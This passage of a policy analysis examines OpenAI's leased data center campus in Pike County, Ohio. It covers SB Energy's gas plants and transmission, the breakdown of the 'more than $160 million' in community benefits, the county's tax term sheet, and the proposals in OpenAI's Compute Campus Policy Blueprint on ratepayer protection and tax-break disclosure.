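SB Energy's $33 billion budget for power plants would pay for more than 9 gigawatts of gas generation, and over $4 billion more would go to transmission lines, according to Forster (2026) in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. The gas plants would be funded under a trade agreement between the United States and Japan. At full output all year, 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants would emit roughly 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. OpenAI's promises for the site include no limit on these emissions.

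The Energy Department said the new plants would supply the data center "at no cost to American families," in a release reproduced in the Chillicothe Ross Chamber of Commerce's *SoftBank and AEP Ohio to redevelop DOE land for energy generation*. This is fairly plausible for the plants themselves. In Ohio, unlike Georgia and Michigan, power plants mostly belong to companies that sell into a wholesale market, so their owners usually bear the loss if nobody needs the power. Transmission is riskier for households because utilities normally spread its cost across all their customers.

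SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, told manufacturers in August that "we'll pay for all the transmission on the project ourselves," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). He also said the company would generate "an electron for an electron." That can't be true at first unless the new plants open early, because OpenAI says the first 800 megawatts will largely use the existing infrastructure of the utility AEP. If that demand arrives in 2028 before any new supply, it could raise wholesale prices for everyone, even if SB Energy pays for every new line.

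### What the "more than $160 million" contains

OpenAI describes its and SB Energy's combined contributions as "more than $160 million in benefits for Pike County and Ohio residents." Slightly more than half of that is credits for OpenAI's own product.

| Part | Amount | Source | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community grant fund | $40 million | OpenAI | Local projects shaped by residents' priorities |
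| Earlier community agreement | $40 million | SB Energy | Local community |
| Codex credits | Up to $84 million | OpenAI | About 844,000 students across Ohio, at $100 each |

OpenAI's cash is about a quarter of the total. SB Energy had already announced its $40 million before OpenAI joined, so the lease did not bring that money to the county. The credits are for the 2026–27 academic year, and few will go to people near the site. Pike County has about 27,000 of Ohio's nearly 12 million residents, so if it has a proportional share of the students, they will get credits worth about $200,000.

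OpenAI's grant fund comes to $5 million for each gigawatt it is leasing. In Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI is developing the campus itself, it has promised $80 million for 3.2 gigawatts, or about $25 million per gigawatt. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the cash SB Energy is paying, but including that brings the total to only $10 million for each gigawatt OpenAI is leasing.

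Families in Pike County told OpenAI that childcare was a priority, according to Sataua, and OpenAI and SB Energy have jointly committed $6 million to it. This is a good example of residents influencing how the companies spend money. If the $6 million comes from the two $40 million funds, it would be 7.5% of their total.

### The county's negotiations with SB Energy

Much larger sums depend on an agreement that Pike County has not yet signed. On November 18 its commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet, a summary of what the final contract might contain. The term sheet outlines payments of roughly $3.3 billion to $4 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings (Pike County, 2026).

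| Payment | Amount | When SB Energy would owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payments in place of property tax | $120 million | From signing until 2029, even if no building is running |
| Yearly payments in place of property tax | $1.38 billion | $5.4 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years |
| Upfront payments | $300 million | When construction financing closes for buildings 1, 3 and 5, if a new port authority grants a tax exemption on construction materials |
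| Guaranteed local sales tax | $1.5–2.25 billion | Yearly for each operating building, on conditions still under discussion |

Only the $120 million doesn't depend on construction. If SB Energy stopped after three buildings, the county's local governments, schools and foundation would receive about $830 million to $960 million over the years, around a quarter of the headline figure. In return for the payments in place of taxes, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, so residents need an estimate of the normal tax bill to judge the deal. The exemption would not cover the $33 billion of power plants, which could add a lot to local tax revenue.

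*Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reported from a recording that the commissioners first saw the whole term sheet at the meeting where they approved it. The presiding commissioner offered this as proof that they were hiding nothing, but it also gave them almost no time to study a deal potentially worth billions of dollars. The vote did not commit the county to anything, however, and the county's lawyer told the meeting that "there won't be any money until we sign the definitive agreement."

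Six days later, about 100 residents filled a room in the county government center to comment. The lawyer, John Oberle, told them, "Nothing has been decided" (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). The agreement was still undecided, but the project was further along. Officials had held the groundbreaking in March, four months before the county began negotiating, and grading had begun. The county still has some bargaining power because SB Energy wants local tax exemptions, but it has much less say over whether the data center is built.

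Residents spoke about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water, noise and their homes. Many had reason to distrust official assurances, including Vina Colley, who has campaigned over pollution from the uranium plant for more than 40 years. Oberle acknowledged there would be "some disruption" and spoke of 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers, about as many people as live in the county. The map officials handed out omitted parcels north of the federal site, WKKJ reported, so some neighbors could not tell how close construction might come.

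State politicians have been more enthusiastic. US Senator Bernie Moreno welcomed the project after "40 years of promises," in comments that SB Energy collected. The term sheet gives an average salary of $110,000 for the 2,500 permanent jobs, or $275 million a year. That is a lot of money for such a small county, even if many workers commute from elsewhere.

### Who answers for each promise

The Compact covers neither site, so neighbors have to rely on other promises. Even without its ownership condition, it might not have covered The Barn, because construction there began before OpenAI published the Compact.

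OpenAI named Saline Township in its January plan for Stargate sites, so residents there can hold it to its promises to use low-water cooling, cover its own energy costs and prepare a local plan. It is less clear whether the January plan covers Ohio, because it applies to "every Stargate site" and OpenAI didn't call the Ohio project one when it announced the lease. In August, OpenAI made separate promises for Ohio, including to report its progress annually and to publish the expected water use once the design is final. It also said that an Ohio Community Compact would turn its principles into "specific, public measures," but it does not appear to have published the compact yet.

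| Subject | Saline Township | Pike County |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | Oracle's subsidiary must pay DTE, DTE bears any shortfall, and the state commission enforces this | SB Energy has promised to pay for grid upgrades and lines, and OpenAI has repeated the promise |
| Water | Oracle has described a closed-loop system, and the state controls permits for wetlands and streams | OpenAI has promised closed-loop cooling in buildings that SB Energy will operate |
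| Local payments | The court order binds the township and the developer | SB Energy will owe the county payments only after signing a final agreement |
| Construction jobs | Unions have a project labor agreement | Unions have a memorandum of understanding |

OpenAI is publicly associated with both projects, but residents would have little chance of holding it legally responsible for either. If bills rose in Michigan, they would have to complain to the commission and DTE. In Ohio, OpenAI promised that SB Energy would pay the full cost of grid upgrades. If that didn't happen, OpenAI could blame SB Energy, its landlord, which could respond that it had never signed a contract with the residents.

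The term sheet offers a way to fix this. It defines "the Company" as SB Energy together with its affiliates, project owners, operators and tenants, and it names OpenAI as the tenant. That definition can't bind OpenAI unless OpenAI agrees to the contract. If the county keeps this wording and gets OpenAI to sign the final agreement alongside SB Energy, the county could enforce the agreement against OpenAI directly. OpenAI could also attach its Ohio Community Compact to the same contract, which would give Pike County residents firmer rights than anyone has under the national version.

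## What OpenAI asks lawmakers to require in its policy blueprint

In the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, OpenAI proposes rules for everyone who builds large data centers, including the companies it rents from. The National Community Compact doesn't cover campuses that OpenAI leases, but a law covering every large electricity customer would. If governments adopt the blueprint, people in Saline Township or Pike County could gain more from it than from the Compact.

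EconoTimes and Deutscher describe the main proposals, which would need action from several levels of government.

| Who would act | What OpenAI proposes | Closest rule in force or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| State utility commissions | Make large customers cover their electricity costs and provide financial assurances | AEP Ohio's data center rate and a 2025 Oregon law |
| Utilities and their regulators | Make connection easier for campuses that can safely cut their power use | A 2025 Texas law, federal action on large customers and a Senate permitting bill |
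| Congress | Speed up transmission upgrades, and restore and expand clean-electricity tax incentives | The 2025 tax law that cut those incentives |
| States and local governments | Limit NDAs, publish the terms of tax incentives and recover them when developers fall short | A proposed NDA ban in Texas and a national accounting rule on tax breaks |
| Developers and employers | Report on water, energy, noise and hiring, share purchasing plans early and help train residents | Voluntary pledges such as the Compact |

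### Making large customers pay their costs

Ohio already has a rule of the kind OpenAI wants. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved terms that require new data centers above 25 megawatts served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of requested data center load then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, presumably because some developers had never been sure they would build. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that similar rates and other measures against speculative projects are being developed elsewhere.

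A 2025 Oregon law puts electricity customers above 20 megawatts in a separate class so that regulators can assign that class the costs of serving it. Critics in Georgia want something similar because households there help pay for power plants built for data centers.

OpenAI's proposal would reach more states than Ohio's or Oregon's rule. But published accounts of it mention no minimum payment, contract length or separate customer class, so it doesn't go as far as those rules on these points. A commission could adopt it and still set terms too weak to protect anyone.

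Even a determined commission would have trouble deciding the full cost of a data center. The economist Severin Borenstein warns in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that "pay your own way" is not a simple solution. Suppose a utility planned to replace an old power plant in 2032 but builds a larger one in 2028 to serve a new campus. The campus's share could be the whole plant, the extra capacity, or only the cost of building four years early. Each answer is defensible, and they could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, likewise reports that it is hard to determine how much residential customers pay and how much they benefit.

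Households can also overpay even when the data center has paid its share. Rates should fall when a utility's sales grow faster than its costs. But Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities combine new, higher costs with old, lower sales figures to "lock in" higher rates.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 for each. A data center raises its costs to $1.1 billion and its sales to 12 million megawatt-hours. The price should fall to about $92. But if the commission approves a rate based on the old sales figure, the price rises to $110, and the utility collects $220 million more than its costs. A rule aimed only at data centers would not prevent this, so the commission would also have to insist on current sales figures.

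States set the rates that households pay, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power and interstate transmission. In *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Jacobs (2026) writes that no politician or agency has the authority to keep every data center cost off consumers' bills. He thinks utilities and data center companies could do it themselves and have passed up many chances. OpenAI is right to address both states and Congress, but by Jacobs's argument it could also do more without waiting for them.

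### Faster connection for customers that can cut back

Under the blueprint, any developer could get a campus connected sooner by agreeing to cut its power use when the grid is strained. For example, a 1,000-megawatt campus that could always drop to 700 might connect while the utility was still building capacity for the other 300.

OpenAI's proposal would reward developers for being flexible, whereas Texas requires it. Under a 2025 state law, new customers of 75 megawatts or more must be able to reduce their electricity use when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. In an emergency, the law goes further than OpenAI's proposal because a data center can't opt out by waiting longer for its connection. A voluntary arrangement could do more on hot afternoons when electricity supply is tight but nobody has declared an emergency.

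The federal government has been considering a bargain similar to OpenAI's. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider national rules for customers that draw more than 20 megawatts and connect directly to the transmission network. Under his proposal, they would pay the full cost of the upgrades needed to connect them, and those that agreed to power cuts would have their connection requests studied faster. State regulators objected that connecting such customers was their job.

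In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, to offer new kinds of service to large customers located beside power plants. One would let a customer connect before grid upgrades are finished if it accepts power cuts until then. OpenAI's proposal is broader because it would also help campuses that aren't beside a power plant.

The Senate permitting bill that Geman described would explicitly allow states to require power limits as a condition of service. A state could then require flexibility even from a developer in no hurry to connect, who would not be swayed by OpenAI's reward of faster connection. The two could work together, with a required minimum for everyone and faster connection for customers that offer more.

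The energy writer David Pomerantz makes the best case for this kind of trade in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026). He wants governments to give data centers faster access to the grid if they operate and pay for power in ways that benefit all ratepayers. He fears that they will otherwise leave the grid. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered site in West Texas with no grid connection, and he thinks it could become the country's largest carbon polluter. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another, of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away.

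Rules for utility customers would have little effect on such sites. They also might not fully cover some of OpenAI's own sites, because The Energy Mag reports that SB Energy plans to build and fund generation and storage for most of the power at the Milam County campus in Texas. Neighbors there may face less risk of higher electric bills, but they could still have to live with the noise and exhaust.

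Pomerantz expects investor-owned utilities to resist at least as much as developers do. The utilities earn a return on what they build, so a customer that makes a new plant unnecessary reduces their profits. Shareholders who put up half the cost of a $1.7 billion plant would earn $85 million in the first year if regulators allowed them a 10% return. Martucci's sources also describe the utility profit model as an obstacle to reform.

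A hospital or a factory with a furnace may be unable to cut back its power use, and it could unfairly end up waiting behind a data center that applied later. Regulators could avoid this by giving flexible customers only the capacity that nobody else could use year-round.

### Transmission lines and tax credits from Congress

OpenAI has wanted federal help with the grid since before Stargate began. In November 2024, its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US* (OpenAI, 2024) called for investment in a modernized grid to extend the American lead in AI. According to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting*, it also proposed a National Transmission Highway Act and "AI Economic Zones," where states would speed up permits and local communities would get some of the computing power in return. Two years later, OpenAI still wants faster transmission, but it now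 puts much more emphasis on what developers owe their neighbors.

OpenAI's proposal to restore and expand tax incentives would reverse part of the tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025. That law ended the main federal credits for new wind and solar power years ahead of schedule. A project that starts construction now must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill that undoes one of his main achievements.

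These incentives complicate the idea that a data center pays its own way. If a solar farm costs $1 billion and qualifies for a 30% credit, taxpayers cover $300 million. OpenAI could pay full price for that farm's electricity and still benefit from the subsidy. Other buyers of clean power would benefit too, and cutting emissions may well be worth the money, but lawmakers should count this support when they assess who pays for AI.

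OpenAI has sought more direct help before. In comments to the Energy Department in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) supported government purchases and guarantees for AI infrastructure, along with tax credits and loans to make financing easier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that November that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers.

### NDAs and the terms of tax breaks

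OpenAI asks states to limit NDAs across the industry, with exceptions similar to those in its own promise. This is weaker than the ban that Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants. A ban without exceptions might lead officials to refuse to hear legitimate security details, so some exceptions are reasonable. But an exception for "competitively sensitive" information would be as open to abuse in a law as in OpenAI's promise, so lawmakers would have to list the facts that no NDA may conceal.

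OpenAI wants tax breaks to come with public terms, measurable commitments and ways to recover the money. A national accounting standard already requires governments that follow it to report the revenue they give up through tax abatements, the kinds of promises they received in return, and whether they can recover the money. But these governments can report a total for a whole program without naming any company. If OpenAI means that governments should publish each deal, its proposal would give residents considerably more information.

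How much a government could recover would depend on what it measured. If a developer got a $100 million tax break for promising 500 jobs but created only 200, a proportional rule would return $60 million. If the agreement set an investment target instead, the developer could meet it just by installing expensive chips, and the government would recover nothing. A good law would therefore set separate targets for permanent jobs and local hiring.

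Publishing the terms would not limit the size of the tax break. If Saline Township's board had agreed to the developer's larger request, residents would only have learned from full disclosure how much they were losing.

OpenAI has a stake in both these deals and their reform. When looking for Stargate sites, it asked bidders to identify grants, tax credits and loans, and to include "strategies for maximizing these incentives." Companies normally seek incentives when choosing where to build, but this gives states a good reason to write the recovery terms themselves.

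### Moratoriums, vetoes and referendums

OpenAI writes that host communities "should have a clear say," but the proposals that EconoTimes, Deutscher and Sataua report include no moratorium, local veto or binding referendum, the powers many voters asked for in November. Even with every disclosure OpenAI proposes, a town could stop a project only if existing law allowed it.

The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, published in March by the AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of large technology companies, proposes stricter rules. It recommends statewide or regional moratoriums and says states should repeal or limit tax incentives. It also opposes special economic zones, which resemble what OpenAI proposed in 2024. The two organizations overlap on transparency and protecting ratepayers. They differ most on whether the public should be able to halt construction and whether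 any public money should subsidize it.

Like the Compact, the reported proposals include noise disclosure but no noise limit, so a state or county would have to set one itself. If a state standard were a minimum, a county could still demand quieter fans or hold a vote. If the state law prevented counties from adding conditions, a modest standard could leave residents with less power than they have today. Which of these OpenAI proposes is unclear from the published accounts, so anyone drafting a bill from the blueprint should specify whether counties can add conditions.

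### Fair competition or protection from stricter rules

OpenAI argues that voluntary promises need support from laws that protect residents regardless of who builds. This makes economic sense. If serving a campus costs a utility $400 million a year and ordinary rates would bring in only $300 million, a developer that volunteers to pay the full cost spends $100 million a year more than a rival that pays ordinary rates. A common rule removes that disadvantage and stops developers from pitting counties against each other.

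Such rules could still favor large companies, because a small developer may struggle to put up a billion dollars in collateral. But OpenAI might not gain much from that. Regulators often ask for less collateral from customers with strong credit, so Microsoft and Google could meet the requirement more cheaply than OpenAI.

The less flattering explanation is that OpenAI wants moderate rules because it fears severe ones. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* makes this kind of criticism of an earlier OpenAI paper on AI and the economy. It points out that OpenAI proposed audits of AI companies after opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required them, and lobbying the governor to veto it. It also reports that OpenAI tried to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Those disputes were about AI models, so they are only indirect evidence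 of how the company would treat a bill on data centers.

Severe rules are a real possibility. Democrats who promised to pause new data center permits won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to a Reuters report summarized by the Chinese news site ifeng. OpenAI's largest announced plans are in those three states. Shares of data center operators and power companies fell the day after the election, as investors bet on stricter permitting and slower construction.

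OpenAI probably wants its rivals to pay their share and also hopes that legislators will settle for that instead of a freeze. Its motives matter less to residents than the law's text, because a strong large-load law would protect their electricity bills whoever proposed it. The danger is that legislators will treat the blueprint as a complete answer and drop the question of local consent. OpenAI could ease suspicion about its motives by supporting a bill with specific numbers, such as Ohio's 85% minimum payment, and by stating that counties may set stricter rules.

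### Reactions since November 5

A month after its release, the blueprint seems to have drawn little public response. No legislator appears to have introduced a bill based on it, and no major utility, union, environmental group or rival developer appears to have endorsed or rejected it as a whole. Adamson's and Steinhauser's comments were about the new name, and Google's Wyoming pledge covers only one project.

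Democrats may be wary of OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million of his own money last year to a super PAC that supports Trump, and Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee. When reporters asked how the company would answer skeptical Democrats, Lehane cited his long experience in the party, including his work for Bill Clinton and Al Gore, ifeng reports. Texas legislators can ask him about the details when they meet in January.
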